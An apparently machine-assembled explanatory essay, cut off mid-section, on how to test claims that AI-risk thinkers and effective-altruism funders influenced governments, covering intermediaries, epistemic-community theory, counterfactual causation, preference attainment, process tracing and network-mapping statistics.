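# Tracing AI risk ideas into government through think tanks, briefings, commissioned reports and staff

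## The thinkers, the go-betweens and the governments

Since the mid-2010s, a loose group of researchers, writers and donors has tried to persuade governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Concerns like theirs now appear in government documents, and several countries have set up public institutes to study AI safety. Think tanks, official commissions, private meetings and people who changed jobs connect the group to governments. Outsiders who try to trace these connections usually produce an influence map, which is a diagram or written account of who paid, hired, advised or met whom. They use it to infer who shaped a policy.

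"AI risk thinkers" are the researchers, writers and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. Existential harm means human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. These thinkers include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s. A separate group of researchers, usually under the label "AI ethics", puts the harms of existing systems first, and the two groups have often competed for the same officials' attention.

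### Effective altruism and its main funder

Many AI risk thinkers came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how their time and money can do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The movement's early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI safety became a major focus later, particularly among "longtermists". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes them as holding that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Trying to do the most good can lead from malaria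 to AI because, if people who do not yet exist count, an event that would prevent all of them from existing is an enormous loss, and even a small reduction in its probability can seem very valuable.

The main funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its giving with Tuna and Moskovitz at more than $4 billion across all causes and dated its support for AI safety to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It chooses causes by their importance, how much additional money could help, and how few other donors support them. The last criterion partly explains why one funder supports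 so much of this field, since few others were funding it.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training newcomers) grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. A scholarly chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, describes philanthropy in this area as unusually focused on technical questions over social ones, and the expected $1 billion is not a lobbying budget. But Coefficient Giving also has a policy programme, and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

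A grant is also weak evidence about whose ideas prevailed. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but few observers would infer that OpenAI has followed its donor's wishes since.

### The intermediaries and their channels

An intermediary is a person or body that carries an idea from its authors to officials. Four American ones come up again and again.

Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. The think tank studies how new technologies affect national security, and its topics include the supply of advanced computer chips.

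RAND, a far older and larger research institution, has supplied analysis to the US military and other agencies since the 1940s. Matheny has led it since 2022.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with technical training in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The institute says it takes no policy positions.

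Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as a temporary body to advise Congress and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Matheny was one of its 15 commissioners.

Matheny also once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and two of Horizon's senior people had worked at CSET, so he connects all four bodies. He may have carried a set of ideas from post to post, or the same people may have kept filling the posts because few in Washington knew much about AI and security in those years. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre, offered the second explanation in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Nevo said that effective altruists were until recently among the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with a long career in the field has probably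 dealt with them.

Ideas reach officials through four transmission channels:

- Research: a think tank produces an analysis and officials draw on it. Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that the institution's analyses had "informed new export controls", the Washington Examiner reports.
- Commissioned reports: a government asks for advice and receives it in writing, as Congress and the president did when the NSCAI delivered its final report in 2021.
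- Briefings: advocates or experts talk to officials directly. The campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, writes Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, and 112 have backed its campaign.
- Movement of staff: a person takes a government post and brings knowledge and convictions along. One Horizon fellow, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, and studied there how such controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks.

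These examples differ in strength. Matheny's claim would credit the institution he heads. Alfour's figures are firmer because they count supporters, but a lawmaker who signs a statement has not yet changed a law. The fellow's case shows what one person worked on, but not what the bureau then did. Research may be the channel that most often fails to influence government. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* starts from the observation that such research rarely reaches policymakers, and proposes briefings and moving personnel into government as part of the remedy.

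### Epistemic communities

Political scientists had a theory of expert networks long before anyone applied it to AI. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Its members share

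1. values that give them a reason to act,
2. beliefs about what causes the problems in their domain,
3. standards for judging whether a piece of knowledge is valid, and
4. a common policy project.

A profession or an academic discipline may well have the third and fourth, but Haas reserved the term for groups that also have the first two. For AI risk thinkers, the shared value would be something like the overriding importance of avoiding human extinction, and the shared causal belief would be that developers may build systems more capable than people without being able to control them.

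In Haas's account, officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own interests are, so they look for experts who can interpret it. The experts explain causes and effects, which makes some options look sensible and others reckless. If members of their network then take posts inside the administration, their view can persist after the original need for advice has passed. Haas expected the effect to be greatest where officials regulate something for the first time and hold no strong views about it. Most governments were roughly in that position on advanced AI in the early 2020s. Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers" and named think tanks and regulatory agencies among the places where experts can gain leverage over policy.

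Haas set out several limits to the theory. How far states act on experts' preferences still depends on the distribution of power between states. Earlier studies of informal alliances between officials of different countries had found that these links weakened once an issue became prominent enough to become high politics. Other critics had objected that handing decisions to specialists shuts the public out. Haas also held that a researcher who claims to have found influence must identify the members, establish their beliefs, trace what they did, show its effect on decision-makers at several points in time, name the credible alternatives that it ruled out, and examine rival explanations. The usual influence map only identifies the members and traces part of what they did.

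Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on epistemic communities had kept to groups of scientists and to single cases. AI safety fits that tradition awkwardly, since philosophers, forecasters and donors have been as prominent in it as laboratory scientists. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton nevertheless applied the concept to it. In a summary published by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they argue that overlapping circles of effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They examined four areas in which its members recruit one another and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

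Their evidence is mainly about how the community holds together. They say that its members' spread through companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into debate about AI, but having input is much less than having an effect on policy. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), treats the study as a warning about a small group with outsized influence over policy, and about the risk that members of a close-knit network come to think alike. Some effective altruists have found the same theory encouraging. A post on their forum discusses *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler's study of the experts behind nuclear arms control. It compares those experts to the effective altruism community and concludes that such groups can influence powerful institutions.

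Daniel Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, a thesis at the College of William & Mary, asked why the movement had *failed* to gain lasting influence in the United States and China. Kalish compared the two countries from 2015 to 2024 and found that the AI safety community had many of the attributes on Haas's list, but that great-power competition constrained it. In the United States, the Biden administration was at first receptive to safety regulation, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a strategic interest in deploying AI then worked against it. In China, the state supported AI ethics principles and gave experts a place in its institutions, but its policy put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that even a robust community of experts can be sidelined when its agenda conflicts with what states want from a technology.

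Events since 2024 fit the American half of this account better than the Chinese half. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and by June the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In China, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that officials and experts had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks, and that a counterpart to the Western safety institutes had opened in February 2025. Kalish may still be right about China, since opening an institute does not mean that policy has changed. The assessment also depends heavily on what counts as "lasting" influence. A critic who says that AI risk thinkers captured the Biden administration and a scholar who says that they failed may be describing the same events over different periods.

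### Who draws the maps

Funders and advocates trace influence to learn what the money achieved and to report it to donors. Coefficient Giving credits itself with having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Self-interest makes such claims less credible, though the people who make them often know the facts best.

Reporters and opponents follow the same grants and jobs in search of capture, meaning a private interest's control over public decisions, but they disagree about whether the AI industry or its enemies have that control. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that Horizon's fellowships amount to the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, says organisations linked to effective altruism are part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose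 push for regulation could handicap American AI. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) presents the movement as a justification for the oligarchy that Silicon Valley's rich wanted to build. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China, and its inferences need the same checks.

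Scholars mostly want to explain why a policy took the form it did, and they tend to credit more people and groups with shaping it than reporters do. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for instance, attributes the 2023 executive order to several communities, each with its own idea of what "safety" means.

In September 2026 these disputes entered government rhetoric. After several prominent figures, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development because of catastrophic risks, Trump called the fears a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Forlini reads the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. If that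 was the aim, it had not obviously worked, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll cannot show that the attacks backfired, because the public was hearing the company leaders' warnings at about the same time.

Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that by 24 September Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist, but Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and those ties may be enough for a political campaign. A former fellow who applies for a federal job, or a think tank that has a Coefficient Giving grant and wants a government contract, now has reason to worry about what strangers will infer from the connection.

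## Stating a claim of influence that evidence could refute

In July 2025, days before the White House published its AI Action Plan, a coalition of more than 90 advocacy groups said that "Big Tech interests" had written it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published the statement. After the plan came out, the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" what the company had told the White House in March.

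Both statements are hard to refute as worded. "Written by" might mean that lobbyists drafted paragraphs, or only that officials share the industry's outlook. A text "reflects" an earlier one whenever the two resemble each other, even if its drafters never read the earlier one.

To make a claim of influence testable, an investigator has to name the idea, the source, the intermediary, the official, the outcome, the dates and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the contact. The table gives these details for one of the matches that Anthropic listed. It deliberately states a stronger claim than Anthropic made, so that evidence can count against the claim.

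| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Idea | The Office of Management and Budget should remove obstacles to federal agencies' use of AI |
| Source | Anthropic |
| Intermediary | None: the company wrote to the White House directly |
| Official | The White House staff who drafted that part of the plan |
| Outcome | The plan contains the recommendation |
| Dates | Submission on 6 March 2025, plan in July 2025 |
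| Counterfactual | Without the submission, the plan would have left the recommendation out |

Anthropic (2025) addressed its submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked the public for proposals. If a draft from February 2025 already contained the recommendation, the claim in the table would be false. The official is often the hardest part to fill in, because governments seldom publish who drafted which passage. The coalition's claim also needs to specify which companies influenced which passages, and what officials would have written without those companies.

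### Kinds of outcome and effect

A claim of influence may concern any of five outcomes:

- attention: officials read or discuss an idea;
- agenda: they take it up as something the government might act on;
- wording: the text of a report, bill or rule changes;
- decision: the government adopts, rejects or funds a measure;
- implementation: officials carry the measure out.

Success at one stage of influence does not guarantee success at the next. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by a researcher named Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments, including ones they reject, to build a record that will survive a legal challenge. A citation is therefore good evidence that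 the agency paid attention to a comment, but poor evidence of any later stage of influence.

A group can also change a policy's wording without changing the decision. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* studied economically important rules and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer language succeeded more than half the time, and requests for a different policy did so significantly less often. A group that reports "the agency accepted our comments" may therefore have only clarified a definition. Wording and decisions can also differ after a policy is published. The Action Plan called for denying foreign adversaries access to advanced computing power, and Anthropic agreed, but the company also complained that the administration had just reversed its position on exports of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

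The claim should also specify whether the contact caused the policy, made it happen sooner or changed its content. An investigator who says that a briefing made a law pass sooner needs a credible date on which it would otherwise have passed. For a claim that the briefing changed the law's content, an earlier draft may be enough.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models, shows why it matters to distinguish changing a law from causing it to exist. *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53, the law California had adopted in September 2025. Hochul's condition clearly changed the act's form, but this doesn't show that she is the reason New York has such a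 law. The claim that California's example produced the amendment is a separate one, because it attributes the influence to California and depends on what the amendment would have contained without SB 53.

### The outcome that nobody observes

Statisticians have a precise way to write down the counterfactual. In the model that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, adapted from the work of Donald Rubin, each unit *u* has two potential outcomes. Here the unit is the Action Plan. *Y*ₜ(*u*) is the outcome if the cause *t* occurs, so that the company sends its submission, and *Y*꜀(*u*) is the outcome under an alternative *c*, in which it sends nothing. The causal effect is the difference between them:

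*Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*)

Suppose the plan scores 1 if it contains the recommendation and 0 if it does not. Anthropic sent its submission and the plan contains the recommendation, so *Y*ₜ = 1. If officials would have included it without the submission, *Y*꜀ is also 1 and the effect is 0. If they would have left it out, *Y*꜀ is 0 and the effect is 1. Nobody can observe *Y*꜀, because the company could not both send the submission and withhold it. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

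The size of the effect also depends on the choice of *c*. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that private-sector submissions on the Action Plan broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, although companies differed on much else. If only Anthropic had stayed silent, officials would still have read similar requests from its competitors, but the plan might have looked quite different if the whole industry had stayed silent. One company's submission can therefore have no effect while the industry's submissions together have a large one, which makes it harder to divide credit when several causes would each have been enough.

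Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The "scientific solution" assumes that a unit would otherwise have stayed as it was. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on assumes that the room would have stayed dark without the flick. Similarly, an investigator might treat a draft from before a meeting as the policy that would have emerged without the meeting, but this assumption is riskier because drafts change for many reasons. The "statistical solution" compares averages across many units, some with the contact and some without: *T* = *E*(*Y*ₜ) − *E*(*Y*꜀). This gives an average effect, so it cannot establish what happened in a single case. The comparison is also misleading if advocates mostly visit offices that already agree with them.

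Holland also preferred to ask about the effects of a given cause rather than the causes of a given effect. "What did this submission change?" is narrower than "Who was behind the Action Plan?", which has no natural stopping point. An investigator can at least say what would count as an answer to the narrower question.

### Influence as participants report it

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür compared three ways to estimate influence, which he defined as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. He gave three reasons why influence is hard to measure. Groups work through several channels, including public campaigns and the selection of officials. They act at several stages of decision-making. They also lobby against one another, so a group that appears to have lost may have prevented a worse outcome.

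The simplest method is to survey groups about their own influence or one another's, or to ask outside experts. Respondents can take every channel into account, including private conversations that left no documents. Pedersen and Binderkrantz, in *Are You Influential?*, surveyed groups in Britain and Denmark partly for this reason, though they accepted that the answers might be biased or uninformed.

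An association may exaggerate its influence to impress members, or understate it to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that the other had the power. Outside experts may repeat what they have read in earlier studies, or rely on common beliefs such as "big companies are powerful". All these surveys measure perceptions, and they rarely establish what a group changed.

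Studies of the AI industry's influence have the same limits. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13, yet most did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The researchers showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms and approached nobody then working for a developer of such models. Their counts show which channels experts considered important, not how far any channel moved policy. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. They stated that they were not trying to quantify how much capture occurs, so the 249 is not a count of captured decisions.

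*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviews campaigns from 2013 to 2019 by a community that included researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, a far wider group than AI risk thinkers. Haydn Belfield was an insider who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was an associate fellow of a research centre the paper lists among the community's creations. The paper draws on anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats. Belfield's position gave access to people an outsider might not reach, but also a reason to see the campaigns as successful.

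The paper's claims concern quite different outcomes:

- On autonomous weapons, Belfield credits the community with putting the subject on the international agenda, and concedes that it had neither won a ban nor stopped military research.
- At Google, about 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, an AI project for the US Defense Department. In June the company said it would not renew the contract. This was a company's decision. The effect on government that Belfield describes is mainly one of timing: a temporary pause, with perhaps lasting complications, in relations between the military and technology firms.
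- In the same month as the Google letter, 50 signatories announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected weapons collaboration. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on autonomous weapons.
- A footnote says that the AI community "proposed and advocated for" the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

The Google case is the easiest to investigate further because it has a specific demand, a named decision-maker and a short interval. The KAIST case is less clear because the university may never have planned to build autonomous weapons, in which case the boycott won a clarification but changed no plans. The claim about the British centre is the weakest as stated because it includes no proposer, minister or date, and it leaves open whether the government would have created a similar body anyway. Belfield's admission that the weapons campaign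 had not won its main demand makes the account more credible than a list of victories, but it doesn't show what would have happened in each case without the claimed influence.

Reports from inside California's campaigns for AI safety laws are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, about an earlier California bill, is openly guessing when it "imagines" that the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Elon Musk's endorsement. When SB 53 passed the legislature, a California State Senate press release quoted Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media crediting Senator Scott Wiener and the governor's working group. Supporters have reasons to thank politicians in public, so the quotation is better evidence of gratitude than of influence.

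### Preference attainment

Researchers can also ignore what people say about influence and compare what a group wanted with what it got, a method called preference attainment. It can detect the effects of secret lobbying, or of officials' fear of a powerful industry, because both should affect the outcome. It can also be used across many cases, so some errors may cancel out.

The main weakness of measuring influence by comparing a group's preferences with the resulting policy is that a match can have many causes. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that alignment between a rule and a group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Groups may also misstate what they want, and a simple count gives trivial and vital requests equal weight.

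In an invented example, a group sends a government ten requests, and the final policy grants six. Five of those six were already in plans that the government had published before it heard from the group. None of the four ungranted requests appeared in those plans.

| | Granted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the government's plans | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| New to the government | 1 | 4 | 5 |
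| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The group could truthfully advertise a success rate of 60%. But if the government would have carried out its earlier plans anyway, at least five requests would have been met without the group, so its effect was at most one request. Only one of the five new requests was met, a rate of 20%, and that one may have been due to somebody else.

The estimate of one could also be too low. The government might have dropped some of the five under pressure from opponents if the group had not defended them. The group might also have helped write the earlier plans. In that case the baseline already includes its influence, and the investigator needs documents from before the first contact. If the one new request was the only one the group really cared about, the low score understates an important success.

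Researchers build baselines into the measure in various ways. Dür describes a study by Schneider and Baltz of 15 European legislative proposals, which measured how far a national position moved towards a group's ideal:

|ideal − initial position| − |ideal − final position|

A positive result means the government's position ended up closer to the group's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* compared campaigns' requests with the changes between the US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed and final rules. On five dimensions, such as which substances a rule covered, 19% of the comments matched the changes completely and 54% did not match at all. Measuring changes from the proposed rule excludes matches already in the proposal, but it also misses any influence groups had before the agency published it.

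The Action Plan resembles the invented example. Two days before the deadline for submissions, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials had already made beating China a priority and were dismantling or reshaping Biden's safety policies. Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) noted that common themes in the submissions fitted the administration's pro-industry stance. Companies may have asked for what they expected to get, so the plan's matches with Anthropic's requests for faster energy permits and wider federal use of AI are weak evidence that its submission mattered. Anthropic also wanted mandatory public reporting on safety tests and continued controls on the H20, which suited the administration less, and it got neither. The plan's support for research into how AI models work and how to control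 them is a better place to look for influence, since a plan to speed up AI did not obviously need it. An investigator would still have to find out who else had asked for that research.

### Process tracing

Process tracing reconstructs the steps between a group's activity and an outcome. Researchers look at what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and what the final text contained. Dür gives the example of Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists. Cowles argued that the group helped bring about the Single European Act, based on its access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in decisions and the timing of its activities. A researcher who studies only one or a few cases can know each well enough to weigh rival explanations, and can put difficult questions to the people involved.

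But the chain often has gaps. A private meeting may leave no record, and a strict investigator may then conclude that nothing happened. Interviewees misremember or have reasons to shade the story, and lobbyists boast of influence that officials deny. Visible effort is also a poor guide, because a government may give a powerful group what it wants before the group asks. Nor is there an agreed standard for what counts as a lot of influence. Dür cites a case study of oil companies that kept the EU from creating a compensation fund for oil spills, which they had strongly opposed. The study still concludes that they were not particularly influential, because they had affected only technical questions. Specific tests for each link, such as hoop tests and smoking-gun tests, reduce these problems but cannot show what was said in an unrecorded conversation.

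Dür recommended combining methods because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, though this takes more work and the results may conflict. What a researcher can combine depends largely on the records. Binderkrantz and McKay, in *Mapping Influence in Stakeholder Consultations*, could compare official statements, automated text comparison and survey answers on Danish bills from 2021–22 because the responsible ministry routinely answers each suggestion from the groups it consults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the governor's working group, provides part of such a record. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions, and explained how it had used the feedback in the final version. It summarised the feedback without attributing comments to individuals, in line with the privacy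 terms of its feedback form. A researcher can compare the two versions to see what changed, but needs interviews, or the submissions that some contributors made public, to connect a change to the person who asked for it.

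## Drawing the network of funders, think tanks and officials

A network map shows who could have been in touch with whom, which investigators need to know before they choose whom to interview or which papers to request. Its nodes are people, organisations or events, and its ties are recorded links between two nodes, such as a grant, a job or shared attendance at a meeting. Drawing the map is the last and easiest step. Earlier decisions about whom to include and what counts as a link largely determine what readers notice in it, such as who sits in the middle.

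### Building the data file

Drawing the network first requires a rule for whom to include. The quickest method is to start from one funder and follow its grants outwards, as Politico did with Open Philanthropy and Horizon's fellows, but this almost guarantees that the funder will end up at the centre.

Starting from a definition avoids that problem, but people rarely fit definitions neatly. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, define their subject as the people and organisations that try to reduce extreme AI risks with private philanthropy. They warn that any such description mischaracterises many of those it covers. A rule that puts each donor in a single camp would misplace Peter Thiel, who appears in the history they give. He was the lead donor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Yudkowsky, introduced him to the founders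 of DeepMind. Thiel then became the first investor in DeepMind, which wanted to build the technology that worried the institute.

The main difficulty in defining the network's nodes is deciding when to treat several bodies as one. Public First Action is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation and need not name its donors. It has three affiliated super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose their donors. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given the nonprofit $40 million in total, none of which may be used to influence an election. Merging the nonprofit and its PACs into one node would make it look as if Anthropic had paid for campaign advertisements. People and their employers need separate nodes for a similar reason. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that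 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money in May to the Public First super PAC, which may spend it on candidates.

Each kind of tie then needs a written definition. "Worked at" may or may not cover interns, fellows and unpaid advisers. Each tie also needs start and end dates. Two people who worked at the same think tank overlapped there only if each joined before the other left, and without dates a map will connect people who never met. For every tie, the coder should record the kind, direction, dates, source and any amount of money. The coder should also keep a copy of the source, because organisations edit their staff pages without notice.

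Two people should code the same records independently. Suppose they judge 100 pairs of nodes. Both find a tie in 15 pairs and no tie in 75, and they disagree about the other ten, five in each direction. They agree 90% of the time, but that is easy when most pairs have no tie. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

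Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90. Each coder found ties in 20% of the pairs, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore about 0.69, which is respectable but much less impressive than 90%. The ten disputed pairs are worth rechecking anyway, since they usually reveal a vague definition.

### What the records contain

The table covers the main American sources.

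| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grant databases | Recipient, amount, date and stated purpose | Gifts the donor prefers not to list, and what the recipient did with the money |
| Nonprofits' tax filings | Grants made, directors, pay of senior staff | Most donors' names, and recent events, since a filing can arrive nearly a year after the accounting year ends |
| Staff pages | Present and some past jobs | Exact dates, and jobs that people choose to omit |
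| Election disclosures | Donors to PACs, with dates and amounts | Donors behind a nonprofit that passes money on |
| Lobbying disclosures | Client, spending, issues, and the agencies or chambers contacted | Names of the officials contacted |
| Officials' financial disclosures | Senior officials' outside posts and income | Most junior staff |
| Witness lists | Who testified to which committee, and when | Who suggested the witness, and any private briefing |
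| Visitor logs | Who entered a building, and often whom they visited | Calls and meetings elsewhere; Congress publishes no such log |
| Freedom-of-information releases | E-mails, calendars and some drafts | Congress, which the federal law does not cover, and internal advice that agencies withhold |

These gaps can make one side of a dispute look better connected than the other. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found six individuals who had given directly to Public First Action's PACs, including Anthropic's alignment lead, Jan Leike. But the PACs had also received at least $5.5 million through the nonprofit from unnamed donors other than Anthropic. The rival super PAC, Leading the Future, which campaigns for lighter regulation, disclosed all its donors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.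 Election filings would therefore show more ties for the industry-friendly network, even if the two had equally many backers. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* warns that its own total for corporate election spending, $517 million, is probably too low for the same reason.

### Turning shared membership into personal ties

Many of these sources link people to organisations or events without linking the people to one another. The result is a two-mode network. A researcher can write it as a grid in which *b*ᵢₖ is 1 if person *i* belongs to body *k*, and 0 otherwise. "Projecting" the network means tying two people together whenever they share a body. The strength of the tie is the number of bodies they share:

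*p*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *b*ᵢₖ*b*ⱼₖ

Jason Matheny and Eric Schmidt both sat on the National Security Commission on AI, so that commission adds 1 to their tie.

The projection can produce many false ties in a large body because it links every pair of members, so *n* members produce *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties. Twenty members produce 190, and most of those pairs may never have talked. The commission's 15 members produce 105, which are fairly credible because the commissioners worked on a joint report. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) describes a one-day workshop at Stanford in October 2019 that more than 150 experts attended, which would produce at least 11,175 ties. If each of 150 people had talked to 20 others, which is a lot for one day, there would have been 1,500 conversations, and about 87% of the ties would still link people who hadn't talked.

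The problem is worse with an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter about ways to slow AI development, had 1,324 signatories from AI companies, according to Willison (2026). Projection links every pair of them, which creates 875,826 links, although people can sign a letter without ever meeting.

A common correction weights each tie in a group of *n* people as 1/(*n* − 1) instead of 1, so large gatherings count for less. A shared seat on the commission is then worth about 0.07, a shared day at the workshop at most 0.007 and a shared letter less than 0.001. Without the correction, someone whose only entry is the workshop has at least 149 ties and looks ten times as well connected as a commissioner with no other memberships. Researchers can also require two shared bodies before they draw a tie, or leave the network in its two-mode form, but none of these methods shows whether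 two people spoke.

### Degree and betweenness

Researchers use centrality measures to find the important nodes. The simplest is degree, the number of ties a node has. If *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 when nodes *i* and *j* have a tie and 0 when they do not, the degree of *i* is

*d*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. For each pair of other nodes *s* and *t*, let σₛₜ be the number of shortest paths between them and σₛₜ(*v*) the number that pass through *v*. The betweenness of *v* is the sum over all those pairs:

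*b*(*v*) = Σ σₛₜ(*v*) / σₛₜ

In an invented network, a funder gives grants to a think tank and to a fellowship programme. The think tank briefs a Senate aide, and the programme places a fellow in a federal agency. The five nodes form a line:

aide – think tank – funder – programme – agency fellow

| Node | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Senate aide | 1 | 0 |
| Think tank | 2 | 3 |
| Funder | 2 | 4 |
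| Fellowship programme | 2 | 3 |
| Agency fellow | 1 | 0 |

The funder scores 4 because it lies between the two nodes on its left and the two on its right, which makes four pairs. The think tank scores 3 because it separates the aide from the three remaining nodes.

The funder has the highest betweenness in the network, although it has no tie to any official. The calculation assumes that ideas or messages can travel along every tie in either direction. A briefing can carry ideas to an aide, but an aide and an agency can't exchange messages through a grant. The funder's high betweenness may be a reason to ask what it discussed with its grantees, but it isn't evidence that the funder brokered anything.

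A single missing tie can also change the ranking. Suppose the aide and the agency fellow are friends who have lunch every month, but no public source records this. Adding that tie closes the line into a ring and gives every node a betweenness of 1. An investigator should repeat the calculation with doubtful ties added and removed, and report only the rankings that hold each time.

### Two published maps

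Such maps already circulate among top government officials. Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks has blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Two maps from autumn 2026 contain similar suspicions in more detail.

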